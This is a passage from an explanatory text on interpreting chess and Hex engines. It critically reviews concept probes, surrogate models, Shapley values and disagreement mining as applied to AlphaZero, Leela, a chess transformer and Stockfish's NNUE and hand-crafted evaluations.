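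### Six strategic concepts in another transformer

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) returned to concepts that a chess teacher would recognize. It studied a 270-million-parameter transformer instead of Leela. Other researchers had trained this network on Stockfish's evaluations. It takes the position as a string of text followed by a move, and plays at grandmaster level without search.

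The six concepts are open files and diagonals, knight outposts, center control, pawn play in the center, pawn advances on the kingside, and pawn advances on the queenside. People assigned the labels rather than computing them with a formula. The standard chess positions come from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts sorted by theme. Another 240 positions come from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces and so makes memorized openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labeled these, 40 for each concept.

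Lomasov and colleagues trained three types of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. The first is a sparse "concept vector", a direction along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. The second is a logistic regression. Both use only the activations of the move token at the end of the string. The third is a small neural network that uses all 79 tokens. For probes trained on standard chess, the table gives the accuracy in percent, first on standard positions and then on Chess960.

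| Concept | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of a/b/c pawns | 83.3 → 76.5 | 77.0 → 72.5 | 63.4 → 56.2 |
| Advance of f/g/h pawns | 84.6 → 75.8 | 77.2 → 70.4 | 65.3 → 59.2 |
| Center control | 77.2 → 72.9 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 57.2 → 51.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 → 72.4 | 79.6 → 67.9 | 62.3 → 53.1 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 → 71.3 | 72.9 → 63.3 | 59.8 → 53.4 |
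| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 → 74.6 | 81.8 → 72.6 | 66.8 → 56.7 |

The abstract reports a 10–20% drop on Chess960. In the table, the drops range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, with an average of 7.6, and only four of the 18 reach 10 points. The abstract's figure doesn't match the relative declines either, which range from 2% to 15%.

Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorized patterns. It could equally come from the probes, which may have learned features that accompany a knight outpost in standard games but are rarer in Chess960. Probes trained and tested only on Chess960 did not do clearly better, perhaps because the positions are harder or because 240 examples are too few for a probe with 1,024 inputs.

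### Are the late layers alien?

For the clearer concepts, concept vectors reach roughly 80–85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy typically falls to 50–65%, which is not far above guessing if the classes are balanced. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent human-like concepts and that the representations become more "alien" in layers closer to the move output.

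A lower score has other possible explanations, as does the drop in AlphaZero's late-layer score for material. The network may have discarded the concept after using it. The late layers have to produce a judgment about one move, and once a knight outpost has influenced that judgment, the network no longer has to represent the outpost. Cruz gives this kind of explanation for Leela, where probe accuracy for future moves drops sharply at the last layer, probably because the policy and value outputs no longer need those moves.

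The information may also have moved elsewhere in the string, where two of the three probes would miss it because they read only the move token. Such transfers happen in Leela. Patching the third move's landing square matters most in the middle layers, but by the late layers, patching the first move's landing square matters more.

Alternatively, the concept may still be present in a non-linear form. The neural probe's accuracy also falls with depth, but this is weak evidence against that possibility, because the neural probe does worse than logistic regression on every concept in the table. It could in principle copy the logistic regression by ignoring every token except the last, so its low scores must be partly due to how it was fitted, perhaps to the small data set or the sparsity penalty.

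Lomasov and colleagues also don't describe any probes on the raw input or on a randomly initialized network, so it is hard to tell how much of the early accuracy comes from training. Both controls would be easy to add. A better test of the "alien" reading would follow the work on Leela by removing the direction for knight outposts at an early layer and checking whether the network's moves change in positions with an outpost. If they do, the network was using the human concept to choose its move, regardless of what a probe finds at layer 15.

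## Why a probe answers only about the concepts it is given

The supervised probes in the AlphaZero and Leela studies all started from a label, whether a Stockfish term or the square where a future move lands. None could have found a concept that was missing from the researchers' list. A larger data set or a more flexible probe would not remove this limit, because a supervised probe learns to predict only the label it is given.

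### The argument

1. A researcher writes the label function before training the probe.
2. Training and testing the probe produce a score for how well the activations predict that label.
3. A concept that nobody has written down has no label function.
4. Such a concept therefore gets no score, whether or not the network computes it.

McGrath and colleagues describe their concepts as "pre-specified functions" of the position on the board, so a position would have the same label whichever network they studied. The network affects how well a probe can predict the labels, but not which labels there are.

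A set of probe scores cannot show whether AlphaZero has ideas that people lack. A network that computes only familiar concepts could produce the same scores as one that computes those concepts plus ten unfamiliar ones. McGrath and colleagues say they turn to methods without labels because supervised probing risks "overlooking anything we have not included in our concept set". They add that it biases the resulting picture of the network towards the concepts on the list.

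### A value with an unnamed part

Suppose that a network's value for a position is

V = 0.6m + 0.4u

where *m* is the material difference and *u* is a feature that nobody has named. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are independent. The variance of V is then 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

A surrogate model with material as its only input will have a fitted weight of 0.6 and account for 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the variation in V. The other 31% shows that the model is incomplete but not what is missing, because the figure would be the same whether the remainder came from one important feature, twenty minor ones or noise.

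A concept probe for material gives even less evidence of *u*. If one activation holds *m* and another holds *u*, the probe can put all its weight on the first and score a perfect 1. Its residuals are then zero in every position, and the result is the same whatever the value of *u*.

To learn more about the missing part, the researcher can subtract 0.6*m* from each value. What remains is 0.4*u*, so sorting the positions by the remainder ranks them by *u*. Here are three invented positions:

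| Position | m | u (unknown to the researcher) | V | V − 0.6m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| B | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The network scores A highest and B lowest, but the subtraction reverses the order. This is disagreement mining with a material count as the reference evaluator. The researcher still doesn't know what *u* is, but can now compare positions that have a lot of it with positions that have very little.

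Real features usually overlap, which makes the remainder harder to interpret. If *m* and *u* have a correlation of 0.5, the surrogate model gives material a weight of 0.8 and accounts for 84% of the variation. The network relies on *u* as much as before, but the surrogate now attributes part of *u*'s effect to material. The remainder becomes 0.4(*u* − 0.5*m*), which contains only the part of *u* that material cannot predict. If the remainder combines two unnamed features, the positions at the top may have either one, so they may appear to have nothing in common. The remainder also depends on the surrogate's shape. If the true effect of material levels off when one side is far ahead, a straight-line model will make its largest errors in lopsided positions, and the researcher will collect those instead.

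Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, reports that a weighted sum of the hand-crafted terms accounts for about half of the variation in the evaluations that Stockfish's neural network produces. Some of the other half may be unnamed knowledge, but some may come from named concepts that the network combines in ways a weighted sum cannot express.

### What a high score leaves open

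Even for the concepts on the list, a high score can have several explanations. The network may instead compute a confounder, which is something else that tends to occur with the concept.

The AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues contains an unusually clear example, although they were not looking for one. They measured how strongly each activation varied with each piece on each square across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. In the first layer, an activation aligned with the square e4 can depend only on what stands on the nine squares from d3 to f5. One such activation responds to a pattern of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with the six squares in front of them empty. It also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8, which are outside its range, because the pattern appears mostly in certain openings, when the rooks have not yet moved.

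A probe given only this activation could predict better than chance whether a rook is on a1. It would also succeed on new games, because the same openings occur there. Testing on unseen positions therefore does not protect against confounders. McGrath and colleagues point out that it only ensures that any confounder carries over to those positions.

The usual remedy is to change the concept while keeping everything else fixed, but chess concepts are hard to separate. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen where the opponent can't capture it puts the king in check, so removing one concept introduces another. Researchers can alter the activations instead of the board, but this may create a combination that never arises in play, and the later layers may respond incoherently. The Chess960 positions that Lomasov and colleagues used are a compromise,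 because they are legal but lack many of the features that usually accompany a concept.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a different control on an AlphaZero-type network that plays Hex. Players of Hex take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. The researchers chose nine patterns from strategy guides. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

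For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without it, and trained linear probes as in the chess study. They then shuffled the cells, using the same random rearrangement for every board, and trained the probes again. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no longer make sense as Hex. The researchers defined selectivity as probe accuracy on real boards minus probe accuracy on scrambled ones. Probes for two patterns known as ladders were accurate but had low selectivity. The researchers suggest that these patterns, which lie along the edges, have so few possible arrangements that a probe can recognize them without much help from the network's knowledge of Hex.

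### Represented is not the same as used

A network may also represent the right concept without using it. To check whether the agent used each pattern, Lovering and colleagues built 100 test boards per pattern. On the boards for the helpful patterns, such as the bridge, the opponent plays a forcing move and the agent loses unless it replies correctly. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win.

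The agent did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result, whoever fills them. A good player never wastes a move on one, but the fully trained agent did so in 25% of the tests. The probes for dead cells and similar patterns also scored lower than the others. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may have no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the outcome. The concept would then be useful to people who want to play efficiently, but of little use to a network trained only to win.

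All the forced positions in the tests require the agent to stop a chain that the opponent is about to complete, so an agent with that general skill might pass without recognizing the particular pattern. Lovering and colleagues also did not check whether a probe and the agent fail on the same boards.

Pálsson measured how much a concept contributes to playing strength. His and Björnsson's doubts about linear probes, mentioned earlier, rest on this experiment. He trained Stockfish's network on a full set of positions, and then trained six restricted versions, each without the positions where one concept was true. One version's training set, for example, had no positions in which only one side had a queen. Each restricted version played 9,000 games against the full one.

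| Positions left out of training | Loss of strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colors | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

Pálsson invented the last concept as one that should not matter, and its effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The restricted networks also changed in the expected ways. The one trained without bishop-pair advantages valued the second bishop less, and the one trained without queen advantages valued the queen about half a pawn less.

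Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of strength was 0.69, so accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in that loss (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The correlation for a neural-network probe was slightly higher, at 0.73. When Pálsson instead used the drop in a probe's accuracy from the full network to the restricted one, the correlation rose to 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the neural probe. This measure requires retraining the engine for every concept, which takes a lot of computation and is often impossible.

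With only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96 by the standard approximation, so we can't tell from the data whether the relationship is weak or strong, or which type of probe is better. The Elo losses also depend on how often each kind of position comes up in games, and leaving out positions may keep the network from learning other things from them.

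The comparison between the bishop pair and the knight pair is more convincing because it doesn't rely on the correlation. Probes detected the two concepts with almost the same accuracy, but losing the bishop-pair positions reduced playing strength twice as much as losing the knight-pair positions. Anyone who had only the probe scores would have judged the two concepts equally important.

### What a low score leaves open

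As with Stockfish's threats term, a low score may mean that the network lacks the concept or only that it weighs the ingredients differently. The information may also be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

Pálsson demonstrated this last possibility with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. His version reduced the 768 numbers that describe a chess position to 32 and restored them with 99.7% accuracy. Any information in the reconstruction must have passed through those 32 numbers. He then trained probes to detect from them whether White has a queen. As the autoencoder trained, its reconstruction showed the queen more accurately, but the linear probe became worse at detecting it. A neural-network probe tracked the improvement much more closely. The linear probe's score fell even though the information was present, because the network encoded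 it in a form that a weighted sum could not recover.

A sparse probe can miss even information in the simplest linear form. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes could predict the count of either side's pieces from every layer, including the raw input. The difference between the two counts became predictable only after training, although it is just one count minus the other. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty.

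The penalty is a particular problem for information that a network stores square by square. McGrath and colleagues imagine 64 activations, one per square, in which the activation on the queen's square turns positive when the opponent can capture the queen. The network would have complete information about the threat. But a sparse probe might keep only the weights for the squares where queens are captured most often, and miss the threat everywhere else.

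A low probe score for the network also doesn't mean that the whole engine can't play the concept, because the engine searches as well. In the Hex study, the agent began to pass the behavioral tests before the probes became more accurate. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the right moves first, and that the network picked up the concept later as it learned to imitate the search.

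### Combinations of named concepts

One objection to the argument is that a new chess idea will probably be a combination of familiar concepts, such as material, open lines and exposed kings, and a sufficiently broad list already includes those.

This may well be true, but scoring each concept separately doesn't measure their combination. Suppose that *m* is +1 if White has more material and −1 if Black does, and that *k* is +1 if White has the safer king and −1 if Black does. Suppose the network computes the product *m* × *k*, which is +1 when the same side has both advantages. If all four cases are equally common, the product averages zero whichever side has more material, and whichever side has the safer king. No weighted sum of *m* and *k* predicts the product, so a linear surrogate model with these two inputs would miss it completely. A probe could find the product, but only after someone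 had added it to the list of concepts.

Researchers also cannot simply try every combination of concepts. The 116 custom concepts in the AlphaZero study form 6,670 pairs and 253,460 triples, and the concepts in each pair or triple can be combined in many ways. Many of the resulting labels would get good scores just because they overlap with a simpler concept.

Taken far enough, the objection applies to every concept, including those nobody has thought of. Apart from details such as castling rights, a chess position consists of 768 yes-or-no facts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and every concept is some combination of these facts. The objection does give some reason to think that people could understand a new concept once they had found it, since they could describe it in terms they already know.

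### A longer list

Researchers also extend the list of concepts. For example, the custom concept for mate threats did well, while Stockfish's general threats term did poorly. This approach works well when someone already suspects what is missing. The idea may come from a grandmaster, a textbook or even a language model, but researchers need it before they can probe for the concept.

It is also hard to tell when the list is complete. The share of the value that a surrogate model leaves unexplained is an imperfect guide, because it also falls when the researcher adds a concept that is only correlated with the missing one. In the worked example, adding *u* would reduce this share from 31% to zero, but adding a concept that is independent of material and has a correlation of 0.7 with *u* would still reduce it to about 16%. The researcher might reasonably take that drop as confirmation that the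 network computes the added concept, although it computes something else.

McGrath and colleagues tried matrix factorization, which needs no list of concepts. It split the network's activations into 720 components, 36 for each layer. One component in the third layer appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. McGrath and colleagues consider such an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. To run that test, someone has to write down exactly what the component is supposed to measure, so the method still needs a label to check a component it found without one.

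### The errors of a probe

The hardest objection to answer is that a probe produces errors as well as a score, and the errors may contain a pattern that nobody put into the labels. McGrath and colleagues found such a pattern in their study of residuals.

They took the probe that predicts Stockfish 8's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained AlphaZero network, a point where it is quite accurate. For each test position, they computed the squared residual

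ε = (c − ĉ)²

where *c* is Stockfish's score and ĉ is the probe's prediction. They then looked at the positions above the 99.95th percentile, which is about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen.

The disagreement was greatest in the middle of a queen exchange. When Black's queen has just taken White's and White can take back, White is a queen down, or nine points by the conventional count, but material will be level again after one move. A formula that counts the pieces as they stand gives White a badly losing score. The probe's prediction is closer to the position's value after the recapture, which suggests that it picks up AlphaZero's information about the available capture.

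McGrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how each engine divides the work between search and evaluation. When Stockfish reaches an exchange, its search continues until the captures are over, so the final judgment includes the recapture even if the evaluation formula would be wrong halfway through. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange and use the network's value for that position, so the network needs to take the coming capture into account.

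The pattern is real, but it isn't new strategy. Recapturing the queen is elementary, and both engines would do it. The gap appears because the experiment compares Stockfish's formula, without its search, to a network that had to learn a little look-ahead. Playing out the captures before comparing the scores would test this directly. If this explanation is correct, most of the gap should disappear.

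The evidence for the pattern is strong for such a small sample. Even if White could capture the queen in one out of five positions, 12 random positions would all have this property about once in 240 million draws. That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers noticed the pattern after looking at the positions. But they report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff. The outliers also form clusters on a two-dimensional map that places similar activations close together. Many other clusters of extreme scores contain no outliers, so lopsided positions alone do not explain the clustering. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless think that the case is probably exceptional and that many large errors are simply failures of the probe.

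The study shows that probing can lead to something outside the label, but it does not refute the argument about scores. The researchers could not tell from the r² for Stockfish's total score that queen captures were involved. They found this by sorting the positions by disagreement with Stockfish's formula, the reference evaluator, and looking at them. Their list of custom concepts also already included whether a side can capture the opponent's queen, and a separate probe had read it from the network with high accuracy.

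Errors are also informative only for certain labels. In the worked example, the probe for material had no residuals in which *u* could appear. Errors in predicting Stockfish's total score are more informative because that score and AlphaZero's value are both judgments of the whole position, and they can differ for a reason. For a simple factual concept, such as whether the two sides contest an open file, McGrath and colleagues expect the errors to reveal very little.

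Finally, someone has to recognize what the sorted positions have in common. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* points out that people who study AlphaZero's games to extract patterns still interpret the machine's knowledge in terms of human knowledge. Disagreement mining has the same weakness, although it requires a human concept only after the experiment, when there are positions to look at. The queen captures were easy to spot because every chess player knows what a hanging queen looks like. The same 12 positions could also contain a pattern with no familiar name, which a person could mistake for noise.

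## Stockfish: both methods applied to one engine

For almost three years, Stockfish contained two complete evaluations. According to Stockfish's blog, its developers added the neural network NNUE on August 6, 2020. They kept the hand-crafted evaluation, so the same search could run with either. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson applied both methods to version 14.1. They probed the network for the hand-crafted terms, then looked at positions where the two evaluations favored opposite sides. The probes showed only that the network and the hand-crafted formula differ on king safety, but the positions gave a first idea of how they differ.

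### The network

NNUE is an efficiently updatable neural network, a design that began in shogi. Its input records each piece's type and square together with the square of a king. Most moves change only a few of these entries, so Stockfish can adjust the first layer's sums instead of recalculating them. This makes the network fast enough for a very large search. Pálsson says Stockfish searches about 20 million positions per move, compared with 20,000 for AlphaZero.

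After the first layer, the calculation continues in one of eight small sub-networks. Stockfish chooses it by the number of pieces on the board:

bucket = (number of pieces − 1) / 4, rounded down

The starting position, with 32 pieces, belongs to bucket 7, and an endgame with five to eight pieces belongs to bucket 1. A separate path carries a learned value for each piece on its square almost directly to the output. This path works much like the piece-square tables in the hand-crafted material term.

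Unlike AlphaZero's network, NNUE has no policy output, and it learns from a fixed collection of positions instead of from its own games. It immediately made Stockfish about 80 Elo stronger, for an expected score of 61% against the old version. The gap later grew. A Lichess post, *SF wiki exploration*, quotes the Stockfish wiki's estimate that the hand-crafted evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker, for an expected score of 19%. The network therefore evaluates positions more accurately on average, but it can still be wrong about any particular one.

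### Probing for the hand-crafted terms

Pálsson and Björnsson drew 100,000 positions at random from a collection that Leela had generated. For each one, they computed the hand-crafted terms and both evaluations, without any search. The collection is on a list of recommended training data for Stockfish networks, so NNUE may have learned from some of the same positions.

Their probes used ridge regression, which looks for the weights that minimize

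sum of (g(z) − c)² + α × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The penalty on squared weights keeps the weights small but, unlike the L1 penalty in the AlphaZero study, does not tend to set them to zero. A ridge probe can therefore use information spread thinly over many activations. The researchers tried ten values of α between 0.01 and 1,000 and tested the probes by cross-validation over five splits of the data.

They probed only the input and the output of the first hidden layer, because deeper in the network the information is more compressed and takes a different route in each phase of the game. Every term they plotted was easier to predict from the first layer's output than from the input. The score for "winnable", the correction for endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed. Material had the highest score in the first layer, and king safety and threats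 had the lowest.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude from the increases that the network learns to represent these concepts. However, the first layer begins with weighted sums of the input, which a linear probe can already compute, so a probe with unlimited data could gain nothing from this step. Part of the gain may come from the clipping that follows, which cuts off values outside a fixed range and so makes the layer non-linear. Another part may come from the size of the input, which has tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero in any one position. A sample of 100,000 positions is small for fitting that many weights, and the first layer packs the same information into far fewer numbers. A comparison with an untrained network would have helped to separate this effect from learning, and the two researchers added that control in their 2024 follow-up.

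The low score for king safety is surprising because NNUE's input should make it easier to probe than AlphaZero's does. AlphaZero's input encodes the king and attacker separately, so a weighted sum cannot detect that a rook stands near the enemy king. A single entry in NNUE's input can represent both pieces, such as "king on g8, enemy rook on g3", and a probe can give that entry its own weight. But the king safety formula also depends on combinations of several pieces, such as the number of attackers multiplied by their weights, and a linear probe cannot read these well from either the input or the first layer.

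The researchers repeated the probes separately for each of the eight buckets. King safety and threats were hard to predict in every bucket, although somewhat easier with many pieces on the board and again in bucket 1. Winnable and passed pawns became easier to predict as pieces left the board. These comparisons are rough because r² depends on the spread of each term's values, which also changes between the opening and the endgame.

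### How much of the evaluation the terms account for

Pálsson and Björnsson next fitted a linear surrogate model to the output of each evaluation. With only piece counts as inputs, both models gave piece values close to the textbook ones. The values were slightly higher than the textbook's for the hand-crafted evaluation, especially for the queen, and slightly lower for NNUE. In both, a pawn gains value relative to the other pieces as the game goes on.

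With all 13 hand-crafted terms as inputs, the surrogate for the hand-crafted evaluation reached an r² of 0.999. This is a check on the procedure, because that evaluation is the sum of the terms. The surrogate for NNUE reached only 0.497, so its typical error is about 71% (√0.503) of the standard deviation of NNUE's scores.

The fitted weights for winnable, space and king safety differed most between the two models, and all three were lower for NNUE. But the terms overlap, and a weight measures only the effect of one unit of a term when the other terms stay the same, not how much of the evaluation depends on that term.

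To divide the credit, Pálsson and Björnsson estimated Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the terms are the players, and the result is the surrogate's r². Suppose that a surrogate reaches 0.50 with material alone, 0.20 with king safety alone, and 0.60 with both. If king safety comes first, it contributes 0.20. If it comes after material, it adds only 0.10, because material already predicts part of the same variation. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

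king safety = (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15

material = (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45

The two values add up to 0.60, the r² of the full model. Thirteen terms can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so the researchers averaged over a random sample of orders.

| Term | NNUE | Hand-crafted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
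| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| The other six terms together | 0.009 | 0.026 |

King safety is the third most important term in the hand-crafted evaluation but only the sixth for NNUE. Winnable has a larger value for NNUE despite its smaller fitted weight, which shows how different the two measures are.

Shapley values should add up to the r² of the model with all the terms. Those for the hand-crafted evaluation do, at 1.000, but those in the NNUE column add up to 0.749, while the reported r² is 0.497. The paper does not explain the difference. The result for king safety probably still holds, because its NNUE value of 0.019 is 2.5% of 0.749 and 3.8% of 0.497, both less than half of the 8.6% in the hand-crafted evaluation. The exact ratio between the king safety values for the two evaluations is less reliable.

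Like a low probe score, the value of 0.019 applies only to Stockfish's formula for king safety, not to how much king safety matters to the network. Pálsson and Björnsson suppose that NNUE has found a better way to judge king safety, but they needed actual positions to support this.

### Positions where the evaluations favor opposite sides

Pálsson and Björnsson selected the positions from the same 100,000 in which one evaluation gave White a clear advantage and the other gave Black one. They went through these by hand and found, as a common theme, that NNUE was better at evaluating threats that take several moves to carry out, such as forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote.

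The researchers print four examples. In the first, White is three points behind by the conventional count, but White's knight can jump to f6 and attack Black's king and a rook at once. NNUE favors White, but the hand-crafted evaluation does not. In the second, each side has a pawn two steps from promotion, and White also has another pawn. Black is to move and promotes first, with check, which the researchers say wins. Again, only NNUE favors the side with the threat.

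The other two examples concern king safety. One side has a queen or rooks close to the enemy king. The hand-crafted evaluation favors this attacker, and its king safety term contributes most to that preference. NNUE slightly favors the defender, who is two pawns ahead in one position and three in the other. When Pálsson and Björnsson looked more closely at such cases, they found that the hand-crafted evaluation often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately.

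The king-danger formula may explain this. In the invented position, the penalty is about 25 units for the three attackers alone, but a safe rook check raises it to about 480. A single available check can therefore make up most of the penalty, even if the king steps aside and nothing follows. The developers froze the hand-crafted evaluation when NNUE arrived, so version 14.1 should behave much like Stockfish 12. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, but an easy test would be to set the bonus for checks to zero and count how many disagreements disappear.

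This is the opposite of the pattern imagined for that position, where the network rated the attack more highly than the formula did. A probe's low score for king safety would not distinguish the two cases.

### How strong the evidence is

Pálsson and Björnsson describe the inspection as qualitative. They do not report how large an advantage had to be to count as clear, how many positions passed the filter, or how many showed each theme, so "often" could mean most of the positions or a memorable few. They also did not write the themes down as rules and test them on new positions.

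A second filter makes the king-safety result harder to interpret. Pálsson explains that one can narrow the disagreements to positions where the hand-crafted evaluation depends mainly on king safety. This is a sensible way to find relevant examples, but it selects positions where the formula rates an attack as strong and the network does not. If the network is usually right, the formula overrates most of those attacks. The filter excludes attacks that the formula underrates, because king safety then contributes little to the evaluation. The broader inspection did find mating attacks that NNUE evaluated better. The formula may therefore overrate some attacks and underrate others, which would fit the low probe score better than a general tendency to overrate them.

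To measure the tendency, a researcher could take all positions with a high king-danger score, including those where the two evaluations agree, and check how often the attack fails. That would be the formula's rate of false alarms.

Comparing single positions can also depend less on the eye. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) divides an engine's evaluation among the pieces on the board. Spinnato removes pieces in many combinations, records how the expected result changes, and averages the changes as Shapley values. In a drawn position with two white rooks against a black queen, each rook contributes +0.28 to White's chances and the queen contributes −0.56. Applied to both of Stockfish's evaluations, the calculation could show whether the difference between them comes from the attacking queen or from the defender's extra pawns. However, removing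 pieces creates positions that would never arise in a game, including some that the engine rejects as illegal. Spinnato first tries to repair the illegal positions by changing the side to move, and counts them as draws if that fails.

### Why two evaluations disagree

If two evaluations give clear advantages to opposite sides, at least one of them is wrong, and both are wrong if the position is drawn. Every position the filter selects therefore involves an error. A researcher then has to find out which evaluation is wrong and whether the error is evidence about chess knowledge.

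Choosing positions where the two evaluations give opposite verdicts avoids most of the problem of different scales, because stretching a scale does not change who is ahead. Differences in scale can still lower the surrogate's r². If NNUE's scores level off in lopsided positions while the hand-crafted scores keep rising, a linear model will fit badly even where the two evaluations judge the positions alike. This could explain some of the half of NNUE's variation that the surrogate does not capture. Converting both evaluations to expected scores before fitting would show how much.

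**Tactics left to the search.** A hand-crafted evaluation does not need to recognize a fork if the search will play it out. In the first printed example, the knight gives check and captures the rook within three half-moves. In the second, the pawn promotes on the third half-move. Stockfish would find both almost instantly with either evaluation. One of the king-safety examples is similar, because the two queens attack each other and exchanging them would leave little of the attack on the king. Like the queen captures in AlphaZero's residuals, these disagreements mostly reflect look-ahead that the network has learned.

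Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge this and treat it as a finding. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's sensitivity to threats to its network learning a policy along with the value. NNUE has no policy, so a network can evidently learn to detect such threats without one. This ability is also useful in play, because an evaluation that already accounts for a fork saves the search some work, but forks are not new knowledge for chess players.

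One of the two evaluations may be wrong. NNUE may miss a real attack, or the hand-crafted formula may count one that does not exist. The second error is more likely on average because NNUE plays better. But that difference in strength cannot show which one is wrong in a particular position, especially in a collection chosen because something has gone wrong.

**Knowledge.** The network may correctly weigh a factor that the formula omits or weighs badly. Only a pattern that also holds in new positions can distinguish this from chance.

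### Using search and tablebases as referees

A deeper search can separate some of these causes. In the invented position, the hand-crafted evaluation gave White −150 centipawns, and the network's expected score corresponds to about +230 on the Lichess curve. A researcher would first play out all captures in the search. If the hand-crafted score jumps to +200, the disagreement came from an unfinished exchange. If it stays at −150, the researcher can search further, once with each evaluation, and compare how the scores change.

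| What happens as the search gets deeper | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hand-crafted score soon rises toward +230 | The network had learned to anticipate a short tactic |
| The hand-crafted score rises only after a long search | The network's judgment replaces a lot of look-ahead and may contain a strategic idea |
| The network's score falls toward −150 | The network overrated the attack |
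| Both scores stay where they are | The search cannot settle the question at this depth |

The second row is the interesting one for anyone who wants to learn from the engine, because a long-term advantage is harder for a person to calculate. Pálsson and Björnsson report no test of this kind, though version 14.1 would have made it simple. They state that NNUE "correctly" prefers the defender in the two king-safety examples but do not say how they established this.

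Search can't always settle which evaluation is right. Unless it reaches the end of the game, its score comes from an evaluation at the end of each line, so a search that uses NNUE may repeat NNUE's mistake 20 moves later. A third engine helps if its training was different enough. Researchers can also have strong engines play many games from the position and count the results, although these games can share the bias.

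Endgame tablebases do not have this problem. They store the exact result, with perfect play by both sides, of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The pawn race among the four printed examples has only five pieces, so a tablebase could confirm the researchers' claim that Black wins. The two king-safety examples have 14 and 23. Exact results are most needed for king safety, but attacks on the king mostly happen when there are too many pieces on the board for a tablebase.

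### What both evaluations share

Disagreement mining cannot find anything that two evaluators have in common. Suppose that a position's true value is T, and that both evaluations make the same error *s* in addition to errors of their own, *n* for the network and *h* for the hand-crafted evaluation:

N = T + s + n

H = T + s + h

N − H = n − h

Subtracting one score from the other cancels both the true value and the error they share. Say that White is a bishop ahead in a completely blocked position that is really a draw. If the network gives White +3.1 pawns and the formula gives +2.9, the gap is 0.2, and the position ranks near the bottom of the list. Another drawn position, where the scores are −0.5 and +1.0, has a gap of 1.5 and ranks far above it, even though the errors in the first position are much larger.

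Two evaluators are especially likely to share mistakes if one learned from the other's scores or both learned from the same source. A different reference evaluator can reveal some of these mistakes. In endgames with few pieces, a researcher can also compare the network with a tablebase, which gives the true result, so *s* no longer cancels.

Disagreement mining also misses knowledge that the two evaluations share. Material is by far the most important term for both, but the positions where they reach opposite verdicts mainly involve forks, attacks and promotions. Those positions alone would give a very distorted picture of what NNUE knows. The probes and surrogate models fill this gap because they measure agreement with a named concept, and they work best on knowledge the two evaluations share.

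The filter also misses differences too small to change which side is ahead. In another surrogate model, with simpler concepts as inputs, Pálsson and Björnsson found that NNUE favors the bishop pair, connected rooks, control of an open file, and doubled pawns in the opponent's position. Each of these shifts the evaluation a little, which rarely turns a clear advantage for White into one for Black. To find such preferences by disagreement mining, a researcher needs to put both evaluations on the same scale and rank all positions by the size of the gap, including those where the same side is ahead in both.

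### Repeating the study today

Stockfish no longer contains the second evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons. They had hoped that the evaluation would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements in the search, but it did not. The old code made up roughly a quarter of the program, and Stockfish used it only in positions where a large difference in material had nearly decided the game.

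Stockfish's developers removed the hand-crafted evaluation in July 2023. The build described in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), timestamped July 11, already includes this change, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up of leftover code two days later. The wiki's date of August 2023 is therefore slightly late. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 16.1 was the first official release without the hand-crafted evaluation, so Stockfish 16 was the last with both hand-crafted and neural network evaluations.

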